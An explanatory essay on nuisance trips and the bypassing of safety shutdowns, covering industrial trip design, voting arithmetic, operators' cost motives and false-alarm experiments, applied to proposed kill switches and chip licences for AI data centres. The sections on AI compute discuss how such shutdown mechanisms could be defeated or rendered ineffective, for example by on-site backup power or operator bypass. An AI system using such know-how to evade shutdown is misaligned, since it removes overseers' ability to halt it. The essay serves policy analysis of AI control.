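# Nuisance trips and the bypassing of oversensitive safety shutdowns, from railways and reactors to AI compute

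## What a nuisance trip is and how safety devices get switched off

A nuisance trip, also called a spurious trip, is an automatic shutdown by a safety device when no real hazard is present. It can happen with any such device, including those that guard boilers, presses, trains, refineries and nuclear reactors. False stops waste operators' time and money, so some operators silence the device, bypass it or remove it. Engineers call this a defeat. The problem is old in heavy industry and now matters for artificial intelligence too, because legislators and researchers have proposed shutdown mechanisms for the data centres that train and run AI models. If such a mechanism often halted computing by mistake, operators might have the same motive to defeat it.

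An invented example illustrates most of the vocabulary. A school has a gas detector in its boiler room. When the reading passes a set level, a valve closes and the boiler goes out. Every Thursday a cleaner mops the corridor outside, and vapour from the cleaning fluid drifts in and sets off the detector. The caretaker sniffs for a leak, finds none, presses reset and waits an hour for the radiators to warm up. By February he has done this about twenty times.

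### Alarms, trips and interlocks

An alarm alerts a person and leaves the response to them. A trip automatically stops the machine or puts it in a safe state when a measurement passes a limit. An interlock acts earlier, by blocking a step that would create a hazard, such as lighting the burner while the flue is shut. *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), says that interlocks reset themselves when conditions are right again, but that a trip should not do so without good justification. Somebody therefore usually has to reset the system after a false trip.

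Plants often put an alarm and a trip on the same measurement. *Safety Instrumented Systems*, a university course text (Lundteigen, 2026), gives the usual labels as "high" for the alarm level and "high high" for the trip level. Between those levels, the operator has a chance to correct the problem. HSE gives one in ten as the typical assumed probability that a person fails to take the correct action when a well-designed system prompts them to, and one in a hundred as the best that exceptional care might achieve.

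Each of these devices can fail to act when there is a hazard, or act when there is none. The alarm can stay silent while the room fills with gas, or go off because of floor cleaner. The trip can leave the valve open during a leak, or close it when nothing is leaking. The interlock can let the burner light with the flue shut, or keep it from lighting when the flue is open. HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry* calls a fault that may stop the system working when needed a dangerous failure, and one that could lead to a spurious trip a safe failure. The corresponding measures are the probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that the system does not act when a real hazard requires it to, and the spurious trip rate, which is the expected number of nuisance trips per year.

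IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, uses the term "safe failure" because the machine ends up in its safe state. The name is slightly unfortunate, since the stop can still do harm. In *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*, Lundteigen and Rausand write that it can lead to lost production, stress on components, extra danger during the restart, and loss of confidence in the safety system. They also note that OREDA, a reliability database for the oil and gas industry, classes spurious activations as critical failures because of their effect on production. For some machines, the trip itself is dangerous. An airbag that opens on a clear road can make the driver lose control. An aircraft's safe state is to keep flying to an airport, and Lundteigen mentions chemical processes that must run until a reaction is complete, since stopping early could set off a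 runaway.

Lundteigen and Rausand (2008), in *Spurious activation of safety instrumented systems in the oil and gas industry*, distinguish three events that people often treat as one. Suppose the school fits three gas sensors and the valve closes only when two agree, which is called voting. If one sensor reacts to the vapour, that is a spurious operation of a single element. If two react, the safety function activates and closes the valve, which is a spurious trip. The boiler going cold as a result is a spurious shutdown. A maintenance log of faulty sensors and a production log of lost hours can therefore give very different figures for the same plant.

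The causes also vary. A flame detector can respond to reflected sunlight when there is no fire, or to a welder's torch, which is a real flame but not one that people need protection from. Lundteigen and Rausand count both as false demands. Better sensors might prevent the first, but preventing the second requires someone to tell the control room about the welding.

### Forms of defeat

ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), the international standard for interlocks on machine guards, defines defeat as a reasonably foreseeable action that makes an interlock inoperative or bypasses it, so that people use the machine in a way its designer did not intend or without the necessary protection. Because defeat is defined as reasonably foreseeable, part of the burden of preventing it falls on the designer, and the standard has a clause on designing machines to minimise the motivation to defeat their interlocks.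 Process engineers use "defeat" more broadly, applying it to trips and alarms as well as interlocks, and including acts that management has approved.

In the mildest form of bypassing, people leave the device alone but stop checking whether the danger is real. The caretaker still presses reset but no longer sniffs for gas, and a control-room operator acknowledges alarms by reflex. HSE treats the operator as part of the safety system wherever a safety function depends on his action. On that view, part of the system has stopped working, even though all the equipment would pass a test.

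Inhibiting the output goes a step further. The detector still measures and the panel still shows the reading, but the valve no longer closes. InstrumentationTools, a trade site, explains that a "bypass" in IEC 61511, the process industry's version of the standard, similarly blocks the trip while measurements and alarms still reach the operator. Shelving is the near equivalent for alarms, and temporarily removes a troublesome alarm from the screen. HSE asks for controls to ensure that shelved alarms come back when they matter again.

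Many defeats begin as maintenance. A technician bypasses the detector to calibrate it, gets called away, and leaves the bypass on. The boiler can then run all winter without protection, though nobody decided that it should. A defeat can go unrepaired for years. *Managing the Defeat of Safety Instrumented System Trips and Alarms*, an engineering paper from the insurance broker Marsh, cites the 1987 explosion at the Grangemouth refinery in Scotland, which killed one person. A control valve failed to close automatically, and high-pressure hydrogen broke through and ruptured a vessel. Several years earlier, someone had disconnected the low-level trip that should have closed the valve. Marsh does not give the reason, so it is unclear whether nuisance trips played a part.

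Isolation cuts a device off from the process, so even a working device has nothing to sense or act on. Removal takes the device away altogether, so an inspector can see that it is missing.

The last form of defeat is changing the rules. The school's governors might persuade the council to stop requiring a detector, or to raise the level at which it must act. This is lawful, and it applies to every boiler in the district at once. It also leaves a public record, which reflex acknowledgement almost never does. Any history of defeated safety devices will therefore cover some forms much better than others.

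### Authorised and unauthorised defeat

Plants routinely switch off safety devices with permission. Marsh sorts these authorised defeats into three categories. Operating defeats cover periods such as start-up, when intended conditions would set off the trip. Maintenance defeats cover testing and calibration. Non-routine defeats cover everything else, such as a faulty instrument awaiting repair.

The paper then sets out what Marsh would rate as very good practice. Operating defeats should end within the shift and maintenance defeats within the working day, and the senior person on shift may approve both. A member of the site's senior management must approve a non-routine defeat. Its maximum life should ideally be one to four weeks, after which it needs a formal review as a temporary change to the plant. A register in the control room records each defeat's reason, method, deadline and approvers.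 HSE likewise expects written procedures for authorising, recording, reviewing and resetting overrides.

Under this scheme, nuisance trips matter mainly when a shift leader believes a false reading is about to stop the plant and has a few minutes to decide whether to override the trip. Marsh allows emergency defeats to avoid an unplanned shutdown. If no risk assessment exists beforehand, it calls for compelling evidence, an assessment on the spot and a formal one afterwards, and says such cases should be extremely rare.

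An unauthorised defeat is one that nobody with the proper authority has approved, and it appears in no register. A bypass that somebody approved and then forgot has the same effect on the hazard as one that nobody approved. Overdue reinstatements are a known problem. Marsh recommends that managers track how many there are, and the Energy Institute, a professional body, has a performance measure for safety devices overdue for return to service after an authorised bypass.

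### Stopping on silence and stopping on command

Engineers have two basic ways to make a trip stop a machine. In a de-energise-to-trip design, power or a signal keeps the machine running, and losing it stops the machine. In the common arrangement, according to the safety consultancy Kenexis, air pressure keeps the device in its normal state, and a spring moves it to its safe position if the pressure is lost. In an energise-to-trip design, the circuit stays de-energised until a command arrives. InstrumentationTools gives the example of a fire deluge valve, which stays shut until current opens it and releases the water.

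The process industries generally prefer de-energise-to-trip systems, because a broken wire or a dead power supply then leaves the plant stopped. Risknowlogy's *Energize-to-Trip vs De-energize-to-Trip in Functional Safety* lists safer behaviour during power loss and fewer dangerous failure modes among the advantages. The disadvantage is more false stops. *Spurious activation analysis of safety-instrumented systems* (Jigar, Liu and Lundteigen, 2016) notes that systems which shut the process down on loss of power may be prone to spurious activation for that reason. Foord and Howard's engineering slides, *Energise to trip?*, present the traditional choice as one between safety and availability. Sometimes the hazard determines the choice. Injecting a chemical to quench a reaction takes continued action, and HSE warns that such active protection depends heavily on electricity, air and other supplies.

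The Norwegian railway signalling system NSB-94, which Lundteigen describes, uses the de-energise principle. The green light stays on only while two controllers each actively hold a relay closed. If either controller detects that the conditions for green are not met, it releases its relay and the light goes out. A fault in a single controller is therefore more likely to delay a train than to endanger it.

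A dead-man switch belongs to the de-energise family. It stops the machine unless it keeps receiving a sign of permission or attention, such as the pressure of a train driver's foot. A kill signal belongs to the energise family, so the machine runs until a stop command arrives. Bad judgement can halt a healthy machine under either design. A dead-man switch also stops the machine when permission exists but fails to get through, for example because of a network outage or an office that sends a renewal a day late. Those accidents cannot set off a kill signal. With a kill signal, a false halt requires a command that should never have gone out, such as a test message that reaches the live system or a forgery. A severed cable stops a dead-man machine at once, but it prevents a kill signal from getting through, possibly without anyone noticing until they send one.

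### The question for AI compute

Proposals for AI include both dead-man switches and kill signals. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that a national regulator or treaty body issue chip licences, which are cryptographic permissions limited by time or by amount of computation. This is a dead-man switch, because a chip would shut down or slow severely when its licence ran out. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also compares a proposed off-switch inside the chip to a dead-man switch. Legislation leans towards the kill signal. According to ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, the AI Kill Switch Act, which US legislators introduced in July 2026, would force developers to throttle, suspend or shut down systems at risk of causing catastrophic damage.

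Cutting the electricity supply to a data centre, perhaps the crudest de-energise trip, may not shut it down. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) point to two recent events in which on-site backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. Operators install this backup to ride out ordinary outages, but it would also make a shutdown order less effective.

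Frequent false halts might lead the operators of AI data centres to disable such mechanisms or route around them. In the school, the caretaker both suffers the false trip and holds the key to the boiler room, and no outsider orders the stop. With AI compute, the order might come from outside, perhaps from the body that issues chip licences or from the US Department of Homeland Security. The Kill Switch Act would empower the department to shut systems off, though The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch* (2026) described the bill as stalled in September. In Britain, ministers could give the order if Parliament accepted emergency powers proposed by Lord Clement-Jones, which ITPro reported in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. For now, Colgan and colleagues find that no federal or state official in the United States could swiftly and lawfully cut the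 power, so a halt would depend first on the firms themselves and then on the courts. The AI developers and data-centre companies that run the chips would lose computing time in a false halt. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) objects that a full-chip kill switch would also disrupt other workloads on the same system, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) makes a similar point about unplugging a whole site that also houses important non-AI computing. An outside authority would therefore lose little by ordering a mistaken halt, while much of the loss would fall on the firm that has the hardware in its own building.

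No one has tested the question directly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* calls enforcement built into hardware largely theoretical, and operators do not yet have such devices, so there is no record of how they react to nuisance trips. The evidence must come from other fields: reliability arithmetic, laboratory experiments on false alarms, surveys of bypassed machines, accident inquiries, and the long records of railways and nuclear plants. Some evidence is closer to the case, including owners who bypassed locks in their own cars, tractors and graphics cards, the operating records of AI training runs, and the way AI firms have so far treated interruptions. Much of the industrial material concerns employees who break their employer's rules to get through a shift, whereas an AI company would be facing an outside regulator, with more money at stake, better engineers and its own lawyers.

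## The arithmetic of sensitive trips and the operator's reason to bypass them

A trip that reacts to the slightest sign of danger seldom misses a real hazard, but it stops the machine more often when nothing is wrong. Engineers weigh missed hazards against false stops when they decide how many sensors to fit and how many must agree. Their calculations usually leave out the operator who gets tired of false stops and switches the trip off for an afternoon. A few hours a year with the trip off can cancel the safety advantage of the more sensitive design.

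### Voting

Suppose the school with the troublesome gas detector can buy up to three sensors. With one sensor, the arrangement is called one-out-of-one voting. Under one-out-of-two voting, either of two sensors can close the gas valve. Under two-out-of-two voting, the valve closes only if both sensors detect gas, and under two-out-of-three voting, it closes only if at least two of the three do.

Let D be the number of dangerous failures per sensor per year that stay hidden until the next test, and T the time between tests in years. A hidden fault begins at a random moment, so on average it lasts T/2 before a test finds it. A single sensor is therefore out of action for a fraction DT/2 of the time, which is its probability of failure on demand. Two-out-of-two voting doubles this to DT, because a failure of either sensor disables the trip.

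One-out-of-two voting fails only when both sensors have failed. At time t after the last test, the chance of that is about (Dt)², which averages (DT)²/3 over the interval. Two-out-of-three voting fails when any of its three pairs of sensors has failed, so its average is three times as large, or (DT)². Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, derive these results as approximations for small values of DT.

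The ranking is almost reversed for false trips. Ye (2020), in *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae*, uses the example of a pipeline with two shutdown valves in series. Either valve can stop the flow in an emergency, so either can also stop it by mistake. If each sensor has S safe failures a year, a single sensor gives S false trips a year and one-out-of-two voting gives 2S. Under two-out-of-two voting, a false trip requires a second sensor to fail while the first awaits repair, which happens about 2S²R times a year if repairs take R years. Under two-out-of-three, any of the three sensors can fail first and either of the others can follow, so the rate is about 6S²R.

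The last two formulas hold only if somebody notices the first false reading and repairs the sensor. If one of the three sensors stays stuck in the alarm state, the school unknowingly has a one-out-of-two system, in which a single further false reading will close the valve.

According to Ye, IEC 61511 requires designers to specify a maximum spurious trip rate, but neither that standard nor IEC 61508 gives a formula for the rate. He adds that safety engineers are often preoccupied with failure on demand and unfamiliar with trip rates.

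### Common-cause failure

The calculations so far apply to sensors that fail independently. In practice, one technician may miscalibrate all of them, or a whole batch may have the same manufacturing fault. Engineers call this common-cause failure and usually describe it with β, the share of a sensor's failures that affect the whole group at once. To a first approximation, common-cause failure adds βDT/2 to the failure probability of one-out-of-two and two-out-of-three voting, and βS to the false trips of two-out-of-two and two-out-of-three voting.

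In this example, each sensor has 0.02 hidden dangerous failures per year and is tested yearly, and the common-cause share is 5%. The false-trip calculation also assumes that each sensor has one safe failure every ten years and that a repair takes a day.

| Voting | Probability of failure on demand | Result | False trips per year | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-out-of-one | DT/2 | 0.0100 | S | 0.100 |
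| One-out-of-two | (DT)²/3 + βDT/2 | 0.0006 | 2S | 0.200 |
| Two-out-of-two | DT | 0.0200 | 2S²R + βS | 0.005 |
| Two-out-of-three | (DT)² + βDT/2 | 0.0009 | 6S²R + βS | 0.005 |

One-out-of-two voting is the safest in theory, but it trips falsely once in five years. Two-out-of-three voting is about 40% more likely to fail when needed, but it trips falsely only about once in 200 years. Reactor trip systems also use this kind of voting.

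Common causes contribute 0.0005 to the failure probability of each design, more than independent faults do. The assumed 5% share is probably too low. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations and proposed shares of 11 to 20%, depending on the equipment, to replace handbook values of 5 to 7%. For instruments that measure level, pressure, temperature and flow, they proposed 15%, which would raise the two failure probabilities to 0.0016 and 0.0019. The installations differed widely, and some had no common-cause events for certain equipment. The *PDS Data Handbook* (2021) from SINTEF, the Norwegian research institute behind that study, has since updated the values with much more operating data.

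The trip rates are even less certain. Lundteigen and Rausand warn that the share of dangerous failures attributed to common causes may not apply to false trips, since a stuck actuator can keep a valve from closing but cannot make it close early. They also compare several published formulas. For two-out-of-three voting, the PDS method, widely used in Norway's oil industry, doubles the common-cause term, while their own formula does not.

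### How little bypassing it takes

Time spent with the whole trip switched off adds directly to the probability of failure on demand. For a test that isolates the system, Lundteigen and Rausand calculate the added probability by dividing the hours of isolation by the hours between tests. A year has 8,760 hours, so each hour of bypass in a year adds about 0.00011.

In the example, two-out-of-three voting is worse than one-out-of-two by 0.00027, which is equivalent to 2.3 of the 8,760 hours in a year. If the caretaker bypasses the more sensitive one-out-of-two system for 2.3 hours a year longer than he would have bypassed the other, its advantage is gone.

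The figure depends somewhat on the formula. The table uses the simplified formula for one-out-of-two voting from Groot's *Simplified formulae for complex architectures* (2025). Lundteigen and Rausand also subtract the common-cause share from the independent failures, which lowers the figure to 2.1 hours. *SIL Calculations* (2024), training material from the 61508 Association, an industry group, applies a rule in IEC 61508 that raises the common-cause share by half for two-out-of-three voting. That gives about 4.5 hours a year, or about nine, a little over one working day, if the starting share is 15%.

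Better sensors leave less time for bypassing. The gap between the two designs is proportional to the square of the failure rate, so halving that rate cuts the 2.3 hours to about 35 minutes.

A bypass also disables more than the sensors. The 61508 Association calculates a total failure probability of 0.00129 for a typical protective system with three pressure transmitters, a logic unit and two valves, with most of it coming from the valves. Bypassing the whole function for eleven hours a year would double that probability. IEC 61508 grades such functions by safety integrity level, and level 3 requires a probability below 0.001. Nine hours of bypass a year would use up that allowance even if the hardware never failed.

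This arithmetic assumes that a hazard is equally likely in every hour, which is seldom true of the hours when people bypass trips. A bypass on a quiet afternoon, with someone watching the gauge, removes less protection than the calculation implies. A bypass during start-up may remove far more, and so may one that an operator sets because a reading keeps creeping towards the limit, if the reading is correct. Hauge, Lundteigen and colleagues (2010), in *Reliability Prediction Method for Safety Instrumented Systems*, keep planned downtime separate from hidden faults because they assume that staff take extra precautions when they know a safety system is off. That assumption is reasonable for a scheduled test, but less so for a bypass set by a caretaker who has lost patience.

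### Predictive value

The operator meets trips one at a time, and wants to know whether this one is real. The share of trips that correspond to a real hazard is the predictive value, and Bayes' rule gives it:

P(hazard | trip) = P(trip | hazard) × P(hazard) / P(trip)

A trip's predictive value is the number of true trips in a year divided by the number of all trips. Suppose a real hazard arises once in ten years, the trip always catches it, and a false trip occurs every month. That averages 0.1 true trips and 12 false ones a year. The predictive value is 0.1/12.1, or about 0.8%, so 1 trip in 121 is real.

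The figure is low because hazards are rare. A more sensitive detector would not help, since this one already catches every hazard. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) make the same point about cars in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*. Even when a warning system is sensitive and has a low false-alarm rate, most of its warnings will be false, because drivers rarely come close to a collision.

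Cutting false trips to one a year would make 1 trip in 11 real. For half of them to be real, false trips would have to be as rare as the hazard itself, once in ten years. The rates in the table, which cover only faults inside the sensors, imply that about a third of trips would be real under one-out-of-two voting and 95% under two-out-of-three. Lundteigen and Rausand also add false demands, in which a working sensor reacts to something harmless, at their full rate under any voting scheme. If the floor cleaner's vapour reaches all three sensors every Thursday, all three will signal the valve to close. A plant that trips every month may therefore gain more from moving its detectors or changing its floor cleaner than from buying another sensor.

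People also learn from the trips they see. An operator who spends five years at the plant in the example will see about 60 false trips and has a 61% chance of never seeing a real one. If he never does, he could easily conclude from his own experience that the hazard does not exist.

Even when the chance that a trip is genuine is only 1 in 121, stopping is still worthwhile if the accident would cost more than 121 times as much as the halt. Whether the operator agrees depends on how much of each cost he pays.

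### An illustrative model of the bypass decision

Ye warns that a high spurious trip rate undermines operators' trust and may lead them to bypass the safety function. He gives this as a reason to design for fewer false trips, but has no data on how often operators do this. A simple cost comparison, using invented figures that nobody has fitted to real plants, shows how the motive could arise.

Let N be the number of false halts a year and c the cost of each to the operator. Bypassing the trip saves N × c. Against this stand the effort of the bypass, e, and the expected penalty, which is the chance of being caught, q, times the size of the penalty, F. There is also the accident. If a real hazard arises h times a year and would cause a loss L with the trip off, the expected loss is h × L, of which the operator bears a share b. Bypassing pays the operator when

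N × c > e + q × F + b × h × L

Suppose a factory has 12 false halts a year at £10,000 each, so bypassing the trip would save £120,000 a year. The effort of bypassing it costs £5,000, and a 10% chance of being caught and fined £200,000 adds an expected £20,000. A real hazard arises once in ten years and would do £5 million of damage with the trip bypassed, an expected loss of £500,000 a year.

If the factory bears the whole loss, bypassing the trip costs it £525,000 a year and saves £120,000, so it leaves the trip alone. Suppose instead that 90% of the damage would fall on the neighbours. The factory's share of the expected loss drops to £50,000 and its total cost to £75,000, so bypassing leaves it £45,000 a year better off. The hazard is the same, but the neighbours now bear an expected loss of £450,000 a year. With these figures, the factory gains from bypassing if its share of the loss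 is below 19%.

That share is lower if insurance pays for the damage or if no one can prove in court who caused it. A company also cannot pay out more than it owns, which matters most for the largest accidents, where the loss may be many times the firm's value.

In the model, a regulator could remove the factory's gain from bypassing the trip by raising the penalty to £650,000, or by raising the chance of detection from 10% to about a third. An engineer could remove it by cutting false halts from 12 to 7 a year. Fewer false halts also save the factory money, so it has no reason to resist this remedy as long as the trip remains just as likely to catch a real hazard.

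For AI compute, N and c would come from the operating records of training runs. The share b could be small, because much of the harm a shutdown mechanism is meant to prevent, such as an attack on other people's systems, would fall on people outside the firm.

"The operator" can also mean a company or a person, and the two have different reasons to bypass a trip. A shift leader does not pay for lost production, though he may have to explain it to his manager. He may also be standing beside the vessel when it bursts, which gives him a larger stake in the trip than any shareholder has. Both the company and the shift leader act on the hazard rate, h, that they believe in. Someone who has seen 60 false trips and no real one may set h close to zero, and bypassing then looks profitable even to a company that would bear the whole loss from an accident.

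### Habit and the normalisation of deviance

Real bypasses often outlast the reasons for them. A technician who joins the factory may find the trip already off. Leaving it off takes no effort, while restoring it means asking awkward questions and perhaps taking the blame for the next false halt. Even if an engineer then replaces the faulty sensor and N falls to zero, the bypass may stay, contrary to what the cost comparison would predict.

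Newcomers also learn which rules count by watching the longest-serving staff, so a crew that bypasses a trip every week will teach them to do the same. Schneider Electric, which makes safety controllers, describes "We have always done it this way" as a common defence of old practice and an obstacle to safety.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan gave the best-known account of how this happens in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). The space shuttle Challenger broke up in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, after hot gas escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. Engineers had found damage to the rubber seals in such joints after earlier flights, although the design did not allow for any. But the shuttle had come back safely each time, and the engineers and managers found technical grounds for calling the damage an acceptable risk. Similar damage on the next flight then looked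 normal. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance.

Vaughan argued that managers mostly followed the rules as their group had come to understand them. She was rejecting an explanation much like the model above, in which managers knowingly break the rules because the schedule matters more to them than the risk. If she is right, heavier penalties may do little to deter them, since people who do not think they are breaking a rule will not expect to be punished.

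The damaged seals in Vaughan's case were a true sign of danger that people learned to discount, whereas most nuisance trips are false alarms. People who discount them are nearly always right, which probably makes the habit easier to acquire. Vaughan also studied a single organisation after a disaster, and books are rarely written about groups that drifted in the same way and came to no harm.

### Whether strict control can break the link

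Many process engineers would reply that nuisance trips need not lead to bypassing, because a well-run plant restricts when operators can bypass a trip. Marsh's approvals and time limits are one example. Kenexis, discussing IEC 61511, holds that the plant must also provide other protection during a bypass. The standard requires plants to train operators on when they may use bypass switches. In the model, these controls make a bypass take more effort and more likely to be caught, and the substitute protection reduces the harm if a hazard arrives.

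Kenexis also proposes checking whether the control is working by comparing actual bypass hours with the expected total. A plant with 100 safety instruments that each fail once in 20 years and take 72 hours to repair should have five failures and 360 hours of bypass a year. If the total is higher, either the instruments fail more often than the designers assumed, or repairs take longer, or people are bypassing instruments without good reason. A manager can track the total from month to month without waiting for an accident to reveal a problem.

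The 360 hours come to 3.6 hours per instrument, more than the 2.3 hours in the voting example. The two figures are not quite comparable, because taking one instrument out of a voting group leaves the others working. But where an instrument works alone, legitimate repairs could by themselves remove more protection than the choice of voting adds. The count also includes only recorded bypasses, so it would miss a wire that a technician adds behind a panel without recording it.

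Formal approval can drift too. NASA accepted the damaged seals through its official flight reviews. A plant manager who approves the same temporary bypass every month, and has never seen it do any harm, could also come to accept it as normal.

Strict control also does not reduce the number of false halts. The factory that can no longer bypass its trip still loses £120,000 a year to them, so it has a strong reason to ask for a higher trip limit or a looser rule.

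## Laboratory experiments on how people respond to false alarms

An operator who has seen 60 false trips and no real one has some reason to doubt the next. Psychologists have studied how people respond in this situation, mostly using alarms rather than trips. Many experiments have found a cry-wolf effect, in which people respond more slowly or less often to an alarm after many false ones. The effect is much smaller when people can check an alarm before acting on it, and one large study of professional air traffic controllers did not find it.

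### Response rates and alarm reliability

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz gave the subject its standard name in *Cry Wolf* (1984). In his experiments, he threatened people with something painful, cancelled the threat, and then made a similar one. They were less afraid the second time. But fear only roughly predicts what people do, since someone can be calm about a smoke alarm and still leave the building.

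In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 students a demanding coordination test and interrupted it with aircraft cockpit alarms, of which 25, 50 or 75% were true. About 90% of the students responded to roughly the share of alarms they expected to be true, which psychologists call probability matching. The other 10% or so took an all-or-none approach. In *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon*, a dissertation on what appears to be the same experiment, Bliss (1993) also reported that the importance of the alarm and the difficulty of the main task changed response rates only modestly.

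Probability matching is a poor strategy for someone who cannot tell true alarms from false ones. If a quarter of alarms are true and a student responds to a random quarter of them, he makes the right decision 62.5% of the time and misses three-quarters of the real hazards. If he ignored every alarm, he would be right 75% of the time but would miss every real hazard.

Alarms in real plants are often less reliable than that. *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) covered a wider range of reliability in four experiments with 256 participants. In the first, 56 students ran a simulated chemical plant. They did mental arithmetic to order supplies while a detector checked containers of the finished product, about six a minute. When a red light came on, they had five seconds to send the container for rework or let it pass. The detector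 was equally good in all five groups, but the experimenters varied how common faults were, so the share of alarms that were true ranged from 10% to 90% across the groups. The students practised with feedback and then saw the detector's actual error figures.

By the second block of 100 containers, students for whom 10% of alarms were true responded to about 16% of them, while those for whom 70% or 90% were true responded to almost all. Of the 35 students whose alarms were true half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of them, another 16 answered some and ignored others, and three answered every alarm.

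Students earned two points for each correct decision and lost two for each wrong one, whether they had missed a fault or reworked a good container. When most alarms were false, they could therefore earn the most points by ignoring them all, which also left more time for the arithmetic that earned them further points. Manzey and colleagues call this a rational choice, though not with respect to safety. The students were in much the same position as the factory whose neighbours bear most of the damage, since they lost no more points for missing a fault than for acting on a false alarm.

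The share of true alarms below which people stop responding well varies between experiments. According to Manzey and colleagues, Getty and colleagues found in 1995 that people mostly responded quickly when at least 39% of alarms were true, and clearly slowed down at 25%. Both figures are far above the 0.8% in the earlier example of a plant with a false trip every month.

### Compliance and reliance

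In *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler define compliance as people's tendency to act when an alert indicates that they should, and reliance as their tendency to refrain from acting when there is no alert. A school caretaker complies with a gas detector when he looks for a leak after it goes off, and relies on it when he spends the rest of the day elsewhere because it is quiet.

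In principle, false alarms should reduce only compliance, and missed hazards should reduce only reliance. If a gas detector often goes off for no reason but has never missed a leak, its silence is still good evidence that there is no gas.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, ran an experiment with 32 students at the University of Illinois, which they published in a journal the next year. Each student tracked a moving target with a joystick while watching a deliberately hard-to-read gauge, and pressed a key when the gauge's value left a permitted range. The value left that range in 40 of the 80 trials. One group had no alert, and the other three had spoken alerts that differed in quality. The students knew in advance whether their alert was perfect and, if not, which kind of error it made.

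| Alert | True alerts | False alerts | Failures missed | Mean response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 0.82 seconds |
| Perfect | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0.42 seconds |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 | 32 | 0 | 1.91 seconds |
| Prone to misses | 8 | 0 | 32 | 0.88 seconds |

Students whose alert was prone to false alarms were slower than students with no alert, and worse at telling a failure from normal running. They still agreed with 93% of the true alerts. The delay suggests they looked at the gauge before believing the voice alert.

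False alarms also reduced reliance. Even before any alert, students using the alert prone to false alarms tracked the target worse than students with a perfect alert, apparently because they kept glancing at the gauge. They could safely have ignored the gauge until the alert sounded, because it never missed a failure. Misses had no comparable effect on compliance. When the miss-prone alert sounded, students responded in 0.37 seconds, about as fast as those with a perfect alert. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are more noticeable than misses, so people may come to regard the whole system as error-prone.

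The experiment had only eight students in each group, and one was excluded for very poor tracking, so the result needs support from other studies. Manzey and colleagues found no clear sign of the same spillover, but they had not designed their experiments to detect it. Their groups with the most false alarms also had the fewest misses, which could have hidden a loss of reliance. If the spillover is real, one benefit in a plant is that operators who distrust a silent detector will keep an eye on the process, though their other work will suffer somewhat.

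### Air traffic controllers

Conflict alerts warn an air traffic controller that two aircraft may come too close. In *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined radar tracks around 497 of these alerts at five facilities and classed 47% of the alerts as false. The facilities with more false alerts did not have more missed or late responses to true ones, which suggests that controllers had not learned to ignore the alerts. Those facilities also did not have more cases in which aircraft lost their required separation.

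The controllers could see the traffic themselves and often acted before the alert sounded, so the alert was a backup to their own judgement, whereas the students in the simulated plant could rely only on the red light. About half of the controllers' alerts were also true, which is a high proportion for a warning of a rare event.

Counts of unanswered alerts are also hard to interpret because a controller may already have dealt with the conflict before the alert. In *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control*, most alerts received no response. In *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008) estimated that 62% of en-route conflict alerts were nuisance alerts. They based the estimate partly on how often controllers responded, so it cannot show whether controllers were ignoring alerts that mattered.

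Some false alerts may do less harm because people can see what caused them. Lees and Lee (2007), in *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*, tested this with collision warnings in a driving simulator. Some warnings came at random, and others came in situations that the algorithm classified as hazardous but the driver did not. Random warnings reduced trust and compliance, while the unnecessary but understandable ones increased both at later events. Kass, in *Unnecessary alarms*, puts warnings of this second kind at about half of alarms from conventional forward-collision systems in studies of everyday driving.

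Even so, people who understand why an alert is almost always wrong may still inhibit it. Diack, Blundell and Li (2024), in *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms on Air Traffic Controllers' Situation Awareness*, reviewed 315 conflict alerts from West African upper airspace between January and November 2023 and found that only two were valid. In 229 cases the system had compared a single aircraft with a duplicate of its own track. The controllers knew about at least one of the recurring causes. Of 26 who answered a survey, 19 said they analysed an alert before acknowledging it, and seven said they inhibited the alerts because there were so many.

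Those seven controllers had silenced alerts, not just ignored them, although the survey did not establish whether they silenced one alert at a time or the whole function. No incident followed during the eleven months, possibly because the same system had other, more accurate alerts that gave earlier notice of conflicts. The survey also relied on controllers' own reports, whereas Wickens and colleagues had radar records.

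Making an alarm more reliable does not always get people to respond to it again. In the second experiment of *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver*, participants ignored the warning sounds whether or not they were highly reliable. People who can see the road for themselves may have little use for a warning, even a reliable one.

### Ways to restore the response

The best evidence is for letting people check alarms independently. In their second experiment, Manzey and colleagues gave a new group of 80 students a button that showed the true state of a container. Each check took about eight seconds, during which the student could not work on the other task. The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Of the 32 students for whom only 10% or 30% of alarms were true, only two ignored more than half of their alarms, and students in the 10% group made the right decision on 98% of alarms.

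The students checked more alarms than the points justified. When 90% of alarms were false, they still checked most of them, but when 90% were true, they often accepted the alarm without looking, although the risk of a mistake and the penalty for it were the same in both cases. People seem to dislike missing a real fault more than a false alarm, even when both carry the same penalty, so the cost comparison in the previous section may overstate their willingness to bypass a trip.

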